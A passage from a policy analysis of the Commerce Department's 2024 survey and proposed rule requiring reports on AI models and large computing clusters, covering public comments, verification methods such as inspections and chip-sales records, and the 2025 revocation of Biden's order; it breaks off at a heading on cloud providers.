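BIS devoted two sentences of its Federal Register proposal to the survey, describing it as mandatory for the companies it had identified as building or planning to build dual-use foundation models. In its press release, BIS called it a "pilot survey", apparently treating it as a trial for the regular reports it was about to propose.

BIS must have drawn up the list of recipients itself, because no company had to come forward first. It did not explain how it chose them. It could have relied on public announcements, its export control work or its contacts with developers, and still overlooked a company that kept its plans quiet. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to identify themselves instead.

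The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing that asked the White House budget office to extend its approval for industry surveys, describes the usual steps for such a survey. BIS first sends a draft to experts in government and universities and to companies in the industry, as a "field test", and revises it. After the budget office reviews the survey, each company receives a signed letter, a fact sheet on the project, and directions for downloading the questionnaire from a web page as an Excel or PDF file. BIS may have shortened these steps to meet Biden's 90-day deadline. If it followed them, some people outside the government saw the AI questions before January 26.

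BIS has not said how many companies received the survey. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client memo from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, refers only to "select companies". The 2024 proposal's estimate of zero to 15 companies covers those above the reporting thresholds. The number of survey recipients could have been higher or lower than 15, because BIS could have surveyed a company that was only planning a model, or left out one that owned a large cluster but had no models.

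The number of companies that answered is also unknown. BIS referred in the proposal to "companies that completed the survey", so presumably more than one did. It said that companies that had already submitted complete information would not have to report the same activity again. In the 2025 filing, BIS assumes that recipients return 75% of the 28,000 questionnaires it sends out each year, even though its surveys are mandatory. Many of those questionnaires go to small manufacturers, and a few large AI companies with their own lawyers probably answered more reliably.

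### Did BIS survey cluster owners that built no models?

BIS's survey probably didn't systematically cover companies that had large clusters but didn't develop models. BIS described the recipients only as companies that developed models or planned to, while Biden's order required cluster reports from a much wider group, including individuals and any kind of organization. BIS also wrote that the quarterly reports would come from companies that had completed the survey and "any other companies" with dual-use models or large clusters. It evidently expected some companies to report for the first time, but these could have been new developers or cloud companies that the survey had left out.

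One piece of evidence, however, suggests that BIS may have surveyed cluster owners that built no models. BIS wrote that the survey collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)" of the order, which includes the clause on clusters. If BIS meant that it had fully carried out both clauses, it must have surveyed those owners. But the phrase is also accurate if BIS asked only model developers about their clusters.

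In early 2024, a survey limited to AI developers would have missed few large clusters. Google, Meta and xAI, which all develop models, owned every private site near the threshold that outside researchers have identified for that year. The survey would have missed more later, as cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave built sites for other firms.

BIS could also have learned about a cloud company's cluster from the developer that rented it. Biden's order required developers to describe the physical security around their training runs, which is hard to do without saying who owns the building. However, a developer that rented 20,000 chips in a cluster of 60,000 could describe its own share but might not know the total.

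### What BIS probably asked about clusters

The questionnaire is not known to be public, but BIS probably asked about clusters. The evidence is BIS's remark about section 4.2(a) and a White House statement from January 2024. According to Mayer Brown, the White House announced that Commerce had already begun to require reports on the most powerful models and on large computing clusters. In September 2024, after reading the proposal, the firm concluded that this announcement seemed to refer to the survey. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, since officials may have been paraphrasing the order without checking the questionnaire.

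Wilson Sonsini used the January survey to help predict what BIS would ask under the proposed rule. This suggests the firm expected the two sets of questions to overlap, but it doesn't show that its lawyers had seen the questionnaire.

If BIS asked about clusters, it would have needed at least the three facts named in the order, which are each cluster's existence, location and speed. According to the 2025 filing, BIS surveys usually ask for three years of past data and an estimate for one year ahead. Most questions have drop-down menus or check boxes, and a typical company needs 11 hours to answer. The AI survey was probably longer, because a company can't describe its safety tests by ticking boxes.

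The forecast for the coming year would have been the most valuable part of the answers about clusters. No publicly known cluster was above the threshold in January 2024. The first two known sites to cross it were Google's in Papillion that August and xAI's in Memphis that September, and they did so only if their speed is measured using 8-bit numbers. Google had presumably planned the Papillion site by January, so BIS could have learned of it seven months early by asking about the coming year. xAI builds so quickly that it may not have chosen its site by then. If BIS asked only about existing clusters, every recipient could have truthfully answered that it had none above the threshold.

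### Would the answers have been comparable?

The order did not specify how to count operations, so a company that reported its cluster's speed had to choose a method. For example, a company with 24,576 H100s, the number in Meta's largest known cluster in mid-2024, could have calculated the speed in at least four ways.

| Method | Speed, in units of 10^20 OP/s |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, multiply-and-add counted as one operation | 0.12 |
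| 16-bit numbers, multiply-and-add counted as two | 0.24 |
| 8-bit numbers, multiply-and-add counted as two | 0.49 |
| 8-bit numbers, multiply-and-add counted as two, with sparsity | 0.97 |

The highest answer is eight times the lowest for the same machines. BIS could have avoided this problem by giving instructions in the questionnaire, or by asking for the type and number of chips and doing the calculation itself. It isn't known whether BIS did either.

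Two of the technical details that BIS added in September 2024 address this problem by excluding sparsity and counting a multiply-and-add as two operations. Companies answering the January survey would have run into both questions, so the survey may have prompted the changes. BIS gave no reason for them, and its staff could also have taken them from the export control rules on chips. If the survey did lead to the changes, they are the most visible thing BIS learned from it, although they concern how to ask the question and not who owns the hardware.

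### A snapshot from early 2024

The January survey does not seem to have required companies to update their answers. BIS wrote that under the proposed rule, companies would have to report "any additions, updates, or changes to the information since the survey", which would have been unnecessary if they had already been sending updates. The rule never took effect, so the duty to update never began.

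Whatever BIS learned about clusters therefore dates from early 2024, apart from any plans that companies disclosed for the following months. Companies have since built so many larger clusters that even complete and accurate answers to the January survey would be of little use for identifying who owns reportable clusters now.

BIS also planned a separate survey for models trained on biological data. Its 2025 filing listed only one AI assessment, so BIS had probably not carried out that survey by then.

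### What officials have said about the results

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who later signed the proposal, testified to the Senate on July 25, 2024, six months after BIS sent the AI survey, but did not mention it in her oral testimony or prepared statement. The hearing covered the Defense Production Act (DPA), and she told senators that the Act lets BIS send "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" to industry, according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). No senator asked about the AI survey, although Senator John Kennedy questioned her at length about Nvidia chips reaching China despite export controls.

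In the September press release, officials described what the new reports would do but not what the January survey answers had shown. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule "would help us keep pace" with AI. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said the reports "would help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, misread the BIS release when it reported that the pilot survey had "found" that information collected under the new rules would be "vital" for making AI meet strict standards. BIS wrote that the proposal followed a pilot survey. In the next sentence, it wrote that the information collected through the proposed reports "will be vital" for ensuring that AI is safe, secure against cyberattacks and hard for adversaries to misuse. This was BIS's own prediction about reports that no company had yet filed,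 so the survey could not have shown how useful they would be.

BIS was trying to persuade the public that the government needed quarterly reports, so it had a good reason to publish any striking result it had. For instance, it could have written, without naming anyone, that several companies planned clusters above the threshold within a year. Instead, it argued that the government needed to know how many companies were developing large models or planned to, although it had asked companies about both less than eight months before.

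There are several possible explanations for this. The answers may have been incomplete or already out of date. BIS may have thought that even a general summary would reveal too much about so few companies. Or the answers may have contained nothing remarkable about clusters, which is plausible because the survey was sent before any known site had crossed the threshold. The public evidence does not favor any explanation over the others. A figure might also have appeared in a speech, an annual report to Congress or an interview with a former official.

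### The Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment

The 2025 filing is the best official confirmation that BIS treated the January survey as one of its regular industry studies. The budget office's approval for these studies has the control number 0694-0119, and BIS announced in June 2025 that it wanted to extend it. In the supporting statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed five assessments that it had conducted since the previous extension:

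- active pharmaceutical ingredients
- frontier artificial intelligence
- influenza vaccines
- older-generation ("legacy") semiconductors
- microelectronics

The second is almost certainly the January 2024 survey. In the proposal, BIS had said it would use the same approval for the quarterly AI reports, and it is not known to have conducted any other survey of AI developers. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced AI models, so BIS seems to have named the study after the models rather than the computing clusters, which fits its description of the recipients.

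The filing contains no AI questions, recipients or findings, and BIS may have "conducted" the assessment without writing a final report. BIS says it typically delivers a report within 12 to 18 months of the formal request for a study. If the request was Biden's order of October 30, 2023, the report would have been due between the end of October 2024 and the end of April 2025. Counting from the day BIS sent the survey, it would have been due between late January and late July 2025. BIS could have finished the report before Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, continued it afterward under its general survey powers, or abandoned it.

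BIS has few people for this work. In the filing, it estimates the cost of its surveys from the salaries of four employees, who handle up to three assessments at a time. Kendler told the Senate that BIS's budget had barely kept up with inflation for a decade, and that it needed about $100 million to replace antiquated computer systems. She was speaking about the whole bureau, not the survey team, but these limits make a quick and detailed analysis of the AI answers less likely.

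### Why a public report would be difficult

BIS normally combines companies' answers before publishing them, so that nobody can identify a single company's data. This works well for an industry with thousands of suppliers, but much less well for one with a handful of cluster owners. BIS lists the armed services, Congress and industry associations as customers for its reports, and companies that answered can request a public version.

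Suppose two companies had reported clusters and BIS had published only their combined speed, 3 × 10^20 OP/s. A company whose own cluster ran at 1 × 10^20 could subtract that and learn that the other's ran at 2 × 10^20. With three owners, none could calculate a competitor's exact figure, but the owner of a very large cluster would know that the other two made up only a small part of the total. Locations are even harder to combine. If BIS had reported that one cluster was in Nebraska, anyone who followed the industry would have suspected Google.

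BIS could safely have published a count of companies, or a range if the exact count was too revealing. The proposal's range of zero to 15 companies may be an example, though BIS wrote it to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. The lack of a published report is weak evidence that BIS learned nothing, because BIS could have written a detailed report for officials and been able to release almost none of it.

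### Who can see the answers

Section 705(d) of the DPA keeps the companies' answers from the public, but other agencies may have seen them. In the 2025 filing, BIS promises not to share survey information with "any non-government entity, other than in aggregate form", but makes no such promise about the rest of the government. Kendler told the Senate that the bureau's surveys inform its export controls and how agencies work together on national security. Officials could therefore have used the January answers to decide how many advanced chips American companies needed, for example, or passed a cluster's location to the Defense Department, but nothing public shows that they did either.

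Public records requests are unlikely to reveal the answers. Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, asked Commerce for every report that companies had filed on models or clusters under section 4.2 of the order. He named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but he chose these names himself, so they aren't evidence that any of the companies had reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replied, though its role under the order was to write testing guidance, not to collect the reports. NIST sent its answer as an attachment, and the covering email does not show whether it refused the request, found no records or referred Holmes to BIS. BIS would probably have refused, since it says in the filing that it protects survey answers under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

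The blank questionnaire contains no company's information, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published similar documents for other studies. *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Survey and Assessment Overview*, for instance, explains which law required that survey. In the 2024 proposal, BIS also directed readers to the budget office's website for earlier surveys under the same approval, "including all background materials". The AI questionnaire may be among them. If it isn't, a request for the blank form would have a much better chance of success than a request for the answers. The form would show whether BIS asked about clusters, whether it asked about future ones, and which number format it specified.

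BIS could also release the number of companies it surveyed and the number that answered without revealing anything about a particular cluster. The companies can also discuss their own reports publicly, because section 705(d) restricts the government, not the businesses that supply the information.

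## Were cluster reports worth having, and could they be checked?

Because the answers to the January 2024 survey are secret, the case for cluster reports depends on what they could contain. BIS took public comments on its proposed rule until October 11, 2024. Trade groups, research institutes and advocacy groups disagreed about how often companies should report, how much BIS should ask and how it should store the answers. But three trade groups with reasons to dislike the rule, CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), asked for changes and did not ask BIS to withdraw it.

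### What the government would have gained

A developer needs the hardware before it can train a model, so a cluster report can arrive months before there is a model to test. For example, a company that expected 110,000 H100s in November 2025 would have notified BIS on July 15. If the chips had started running on November 1 at 35% utilization, they could have finished 10^26 operations around December 1, four and a half months after the notification.

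The same rule would have required developers to report large training runs planned within six months, which would have given a similar warning. Cluster reports add the most when nobody has decided what to train yet, or when the developer does not own the hardware. A developer can change its plans for a model in a week, but an order for 110,000 chips takes months to fill and is expensive to cancel.

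*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, raised the question of who owns the hardware. Developers often don't own or control the chips they train on, so a list of developers leaves out some of the companies that do. A list of hardware owners also stays accurate when a cloud company's customers change, which may happen from one month to the next.

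Reports could also help officials decide which sites to protect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, wanted BIS to use them to identify critical infrastructure and weak security. The three facts in Biden's order (existence, location and computing power) would let officials rank sites by size, but not judge how well owners guard them or how quickly staff could shut them down. MIRI mentioned a data center fire in France where cutting the electricity took three hours. It asked BIS to collect each cluster's shutdown steps and find out who may order a shutdown.

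MIRI proposed adding clusters to BIS's list of topics for questions, which had left them out. The new topic would have covered the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of each cluster, including its inventory of chips, the speed of the connections between them, the site's electricity use, any hardware sold in the past six months, and the shares of computing used for training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

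How much warning the reports gave would also have depended on the threshold. Chaudhry suggested in a footnote that 10^19 OP/s might be better than 10^20, because a cluster of that speed could train a model of 10^26 operations in about a quarter of a year. The calculation assumes that the chips always run at full speed:

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

At 35% utilization, the run would take about 331 days on a 10^19 OP/s cluster, and finishing it in a quarter would require about 3.6 × 10^19 OP/s. Both speeds are closer than 10^20 to the cluster size a patient developer needs. With a threshold of 10^19, BIS would have learned of Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s, which was below the actual threshold in any number format without sparsity. The lower threshold would also have covered companies with about 10,000 H100s, making it harder for BIS to claim that the rule affected only a handful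 of very large firms.

### How much work, and how often

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and said BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year per company was too low. A report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, testing and legal, it said, as well as the business teams that forecast customer demand. The Chamber did not offer its own estimate. CCIA said BIS would also have to review a large amount of information quickly, and SIIA thought the volume could make the reports less valuable to the bureau.

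Supporters thought the reports would cost little. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the cost minimal next to that of running a large cluster. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 333 hours BIS estimated would cost about $100,000 a year, while 50,500 H100s with their servers and network cost about $1.8 billion. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the reports would cost less than 0.1% of the hardware's price. Their cost is a weaker argument against them than the staff time BIS would have needed to read them, since the bureau had only a few people for its surveys.

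Answering the questions about models would have been most of the work. SIIA's detailed complaints concern performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous abilities, the role of outside evaluators, and pauses in development, and none concerns clusters. SIIA described the benchmarks as part of "the survey", which suggests that some of its members had seen the January questionnaire.

The commenters disagreed more sharply about how often companies should report. The trade groups wanted one or two reports a year. Several supporters wanted companies to tell BIS about important events between quarterly reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for this in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, made a similar request in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, although it considered the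 rule narrow and easy to comply with.

| Commenter | How often | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30; a short confirmation for clusters already reported |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Fewer questions; isolated storage for the answers |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | A clear answer on whether owners must report the same cluster again |
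| Chaudhry | Quarterly, and within a week of unforeseen model behavior | A registry of large groups of chips; reports from chipmakers; a confidential channel for workers |
| IAPS | Quarterly, with extra reports on request | A voluntary channel for staff and third parties; rules for sharing information outside BIS |
| MIRI | Quarterly, and promptly after an unplanned development | Explicit questions about clusters |
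| Center for AI Policy | Quarterly | An encrypted file-sharing platform; a clearer list of required information |
| Encode Justice | Quarterly, with extra requests around large training runs and releases | A review of the thresholds twice a year |

An annual report with a six-month forecast would have left long gaps. A company that filed in January could have decided on a cluster in February, finished it in October and told BIS the following January, when the machines had been running for three months. Quarterly reports would have shortened the gap but might not have closed it for a company that builds as fast as xAI. MIRI suggested giving companies about one business week to report a large training run they had not planned when they filed.

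Reporting deadlines tied to events would probably have suited both the government and cluster owners better than a fixed calendar. Few companies order enough chips to cross the threshold, and a finished cluster changes little from one quarter to the next. An owner could have reported the order, the completion and any large expansion within a week of each, then confirmed once a year that the cluster was still running.

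### A central list of sensitive sites

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" but proposed to collect notifications by email. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held data. It warned against the common practice of emailing an encrypted attachment and sending its password in a separate message, because an intruder who gets into the inbox would find both. It suggested an online portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses to collect software makers' statements about their security.

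Supporters of the rule worried about this too. MIRI, which wanted BIS to collect more than almost anyone else did, wrote that leaks "would be a large security liability to the data centers". It proposed tiers of secrecy, with details of cybersecurity measures in the highest tier and test results in a middle tier that BIS could share with trusted agencies. It also argued that secrecy should not excuse weak oversight.

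The harm from a breach would depend on what BIS stores. An attacker would gain little from the address of a site that already appears in satellite images and building permits. But MIRI asked for the access rules, monitoring systems and shutdown steps of every large American cluster, which would be a valuable target. IAPS wanted BIS to make it easier to share urgent safety information with other organizations, and any sharing would create more copies for an attacker to steal.

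BIS could have avoided much of this risk by collecting only the three facts in the order and leaving security documents with the owners. Officials could then have read the documents on site when they had a reason to. Comparing security across sites would have been slower, but the worst possible leak would have been fairly small.

### What the public already knew

Another objection is that researchers already publish the locations and approximate sizes of many large clusters, so officials could look them up. This is a fair point about the existence and location of the biggest sites, but a weaker one about a site's speed and network, which outsiders cannot measure well enough to settle borderline cases.

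An owner's report would also come earlier, because the owner knows which chips a site will hold once it signs the contract. Outsiders notice a site when a company applies for a permit or starts construction, and they may not learn which chips it will hold until much later.

### Does computing power still show who can build dangerous models?

The main objection to the thresholds is that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, granted in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that data on the industry would help the government understand the industry's strengths and vulnerabilities. But it expected some models trained with a lot of computing power to be harmless, and some trained with less to be more dangerous. It asked BIS to use performance thresholds instead, in line with draft guidelines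 from another part of the Commerce Department that recommend judging models by their capabilities.

Relying on test results would not work for clusters, which have no test scores. A developer can measure a model's performance only after at least some of the training is done, so BIS would have lost the early warning if it had waited for test results. The think tank's examples all concern models, so its argument applies mainly to the 10^26 threshold.

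Still, the argument matters for clusters, because officials care about them mostly as places to train models. MIRI wrote that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held for the three years after Biden signed the order, the computing needed fell by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23. A developer could then match the performance of a 2023 training run of 10^26 operations with about 4.4 × 10^24. Using 16-bit numbers, about 4,500 H100s could do this in the time the original run would have taken on 101,000. The estimate is based on past progress and may not hold for every kind of model, but it implies that a list of clusters above 10^20 OP/s would omit more and more of the companies able to train a model of any fixed ability.

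The list would still include the companies best placed to train the most capable models, because better methods also help the owners of large clusters. MIRI similarly called computing power an imperfect measure but the best one available. It also noted that a finished model can perform better if it uses more computing for each answer, as OpenAI's o1 model did in 2024. Clusters that only answer users' requests therefore matter more than they did when Biden signed the order, and hardware reports cover them too.

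### How BIS could have checked a report

Under the proposed rule, BIS could return an incomplete filing, but the rule has no step for checking whether a complete one is true. The 2023 order had the same weakness. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (March 2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote that the order lacked a practical means of enforcement, such as random inspections. They also warned that AI companies' self-reports may not always be reliable, because the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

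Clusters are easier to check than training runs. An inspector can count the machines in a cluster, but needs trustworthy records of past calculations to confirm how many operations a developer used last spring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

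The inspection power in section 705 would let officials check a report on site. The 110,000 H100s in the example would fill 13,750 eight-chip servers. Inspectors could count the servers, open a random sample to confirm the chip type, and look up the speed of the network switches. If 5% of the servers held different chips from those reported, checking 60 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

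Ansari says physical inspection is possible now but takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. With BIS's small staff, inspectors might have visited a few sites a year. They would also need an address, so inspections are better at correcting a false report than at finding an unreported cluster.

Chip sales records can reveal missing cluster reports. Chaudhry asked BIS to require chipmakers to report large purchases and the buyers' names, and to require data centers to report the types and numbers of their chips. BIS could then compare the two lists. If Nvidia reported selling 120,000 chips to a company that had reported no cluster, BIS would know to question that company. BIS could probably have sent chipmakers a questionnaire about these sales under section 705, without a new law.

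A sales record shows who bought the chips but not where they are or whether they are connected in one network. Sales records also become less useful for tracing chips when a buyer resells them, and there may be no sales record when a company such as Google designs chips for its own data centers. Chaudhry wanted buyers to report resales, and wanted sellers to begin confirming chips' locations electronically within a year.

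Electronic location checks time how long a chip takes to sign and return a coded challenge from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. Ansari rates the software version as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Such a check could confirm that chips are in Tennessee and not abroad, but it would not identify the building.

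Utilities already meter electricity at large sites, and a meter reading can rule out some claims. A site that never draws more than 20 megawatts can't be running 50,500 H100s at full power, because the chips alone would need 35 megawatts. Inferring a cluster's size from a high reading is much harder, because a 100-megawatt site could hold enough Rubin chips to exceed the threshold many times over, older chips that fall below it, or ordinary web servers. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead an observer to mistake other work for AI training.

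A single training run may also draw too little power to notice. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is about 0.2% of the power that 101,000 H100s draw. The contract with the electricity company may be the more useful record for cluster reports, because owners of large sites often sign it long before the chips arrive. MIRI asked BIS to collect these contracts.

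Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government, much as banks keep records and verify identities to stop money laundering. Cloud companies could protect customers' models, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. They already know how much hardware each customer uses and for how long, because they need this information to send bills and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computing it used, without reading the customer's code. The companies could not confirm details such as the training data.

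At the time, the order asked cloud companies to report only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers that use enough computing to train the most advanced models. Ansari later reported that software had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

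These records are much better for checking a developer's report than a cluster owner's. When a cloud company reports its own cluster, its own billing records are not independent evidence. BIS would have had to ask the customers, and Chaudhry asked for developers to report which hardware they use. A company that owns its cluster and trains its own models there, as Meta and xAI did in 2024, has no outside customer or provider to confirm its figures. For those companies, BIS would have had to rely on chip sales, electricity records and visits. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so officials would need to compare records from all of them.

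Workers may know about a cluster that its owner did not report, since building one takes many electricians, network engineers and suppliers. Chaudhry and IAPS both asked BIS to give insiders a way to report directly. They were thinking mainly of safety problems with models, but insiders could also have used it to alert BIS to unreported hardware.

### Did the 2023 order prove that reporting works?

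Ansari argues that the order set an important precedent, even though Trump revoked it, by showing that governments can administer reporting requirements based on computing power and that reporting by cloud providers is "operationally feasible". Ansari adds that the accuracy and completeness of such reports have not been tested against companies that try to cheat.

The claim about administration has some support. BIS sent the January survey on time and companies answered it, which shows that an agency with existing survey powers can question a small group of companies it has chosen itself. The survey did not test whether companies would reliably recognize when they had crossed a threshold and report on their own every quarter, because BIS never put that system into effect. It could hardly have tested the cluster threshold either, since no publicly known cluster had reached it in January 2024.

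The claim about cloud providers has much less support. The January survey may not have reached cloud companies that built no models. The order's reports on foreign customers depended on a separate rule, which Commerce proposed in January 2024 and is not known to have put into force before the revocation. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported checking customers' identities but advised BIS to delay the rule's AI monitoring provisions until allied countries adopted similar rules.

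BIS conducted only one survey, so it had no later reports to compare with the companies' forecasts. A second round of cluster reports would have provided better evidence. MIRI suggested that BIS track how accurately companies predict their plans for the next six months, which is simple for hardware. If a company announced a cluster in July, it should have been able to show BIS the machines by January or explain the delay.

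## What ended in January 2025, and what did not?

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The 2023 order is item (ggg) on its list. Trump justified the revocations by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation. The text mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order.

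Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which is about AI alone. It set a policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It also told three White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so. If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order set no deadline for finishing the review.

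Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025. Some writers credit the order of January 23 instead, probably because the White House did so itself. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025) describes the January 23 order as revoking Biden's, and Trump repeated this in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 (Federal Register (2025)). But the January 23 order has no clause revoking the 2023 order and refers to the revocation as already done. Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025, correctly names Executive Order 14148, and the notes to the U.S. Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, agree. No company is known to have owed a report in the three days between the two orders.

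### The administration's reasons

The first order did not give reasons for the repeal, but the fact sheet did. In it, the White House wrote that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in technology. It also objected to "government control" over AI development. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025) noted that Trump had promised the repeal in his campaign.

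Neither the fact sheet nor the two orders mention clusters, and the reasons they give do not apply well to cluster reports. An owner who reports a cluster's existence, location and speed can still build and use it. Most of the paperwork under the 2024 proposal would have concerned models. A supporter of the administration's view could reply that reports are a first step toward licensing or limiting clusters, because a government would need a list of them first.

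The public arguments for reporting mostly date from before the 2024 election. BIS said its rule would foster innovation while guarding against abuse, and supporters pointed out that reports cost very little compared with the hardware. Supporters could also have appealed to the new policy, since an administration that wants American dominance in AI for national security has its own reason to know how much computing power American companies hold, and where. Officials could have kept the questions about clusters and dropped those about safety tests, but they are not known to have considered this.

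Trump does not seem to object to all reporting. In the December 2025 order, he told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would not cover clusters, and its main purpose appears to be to override conflicting state laws. He also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many state AI laws, but told them to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. That legislation would probably not prevent a state from requiring its own cluster reports.

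### The duty to report and the answers already collected

Trump's revocation of Biden's order immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*. It changed little for cluster owners, since Commerce had asked for reports only once. The revocation ended Biden's instruction to Commerce, and with it the order's default thresholds. The exemptions Trump ordered three days later made no difference to cluster owners, because BIS had no continuing requirement to exempt them from.

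As far as is known, BIS kept the answers to the January 2024 survey. Neither of Trump's orders mentions them, and federal records law does not let an agency simply destroy what it has collected. The answers are confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, so that protection did not end with Biden's order. However, the review that Trump ordered also covered the survey, and officials may have used the review to stop further analysis of the answers.

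### Did BIS withdraw the proposed rule?

When a president revokes an order, rules that agencies have proposed under it remain proposed until the agencies withdraw them, usually with a notice in the Federal Register. BIS never made its quarterly reporting rule final, and it is not known to have published a notice withdrawing it.

The Unified Agenda is the government's regular list of rules that agencies are working on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives this rule's identification number as RIN 0694-AJ55. In September 2025, more than seven months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) showed the rule still listed under "Final Rule Stage" in the Agenda's spring 2025 edition.

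That heading is only weak evidence that BIS was about to issue the rule. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) defines the stage as one in which an agency plans to publish a final rule or "take other final action", which could include a withdrawal. The entry also lacked the mark that Export Compliance Daily gives to new items, so BIS had probably carried it over from an earlier edition. Agencies don't have to follow the agenda.

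The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized Commerce's agenda that year under four headings (short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules), and the AI reporting rule appears under none of them. The firm lists seven withdrawn rules, at least four of which were in the 2025 list, so Commerce had evidently been clearing out old entries. But the firm covers only rules that affect international trade, and it may have left out a domestic survey as irrelevant. BIS could also have withdrawn the rule in time for an earlier edition, since the agenda shows a withdrawal only once. The entry for RIN 0694-AJ55 in the online agenda would settle the question. The government posted the 2026 edition on July 3, according to LeadingAge (2026).

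Either way, nobody has to file quarterly reports, because a proposed rule binds no one. If the proposal is still open, BIS could in theory finish it. The draft's legal basis, as printed in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), is the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 order delegating its powers, and Biden's 2023 order. BIS would have to delete Biden's order, though the other two authorities would probably be enough. It would also need a new explanation for the rule, which it had presented as a way to carry out Biden's order. An order Trump signed on January 31, 2025 also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, although rules on national security functions are exempt. BIS would probably find it easier to start over.

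### Why Commerce can still send a survey

Trump canceled an instruction to use the survey power, but the power itself comes from section 705, which only Congress can repeal. Commerce holds it through Obama's 2012 delegation. That delegation is not on Trump's list of revoked orders, the oldest of which dates from January 20, 2021. Both of Trump's January orders also state that they do not impair "the authority granted by law" to a department. But section 705 grants the power to the President, so Commerce's authority depends more on the surviving delegation than on this clause.

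Commerce could repeat the January 2024 survey without a new executive order or regulation. An official with proper authority would have to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, as Biden himself did in 2023. The other legal conditions would be the same as in 2024, and BIS could again use its existing paperwork approval if that approval covers the questions.

BIS first sent the survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. It now has a questionnaire to start from, so it could probably send another survey faster, as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. Congress has extended the act only to December 11, 2026.

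Bringing back quarterly reports would take longer because BIS would need a regulation to make companies report without first receiving a letter. If it started over, it would also need a new round of public comments. The larger obstacle to either kind of report is political, since Commerce answers to a president who has called Biden's order an attempt to "paralyze" the AI industry.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

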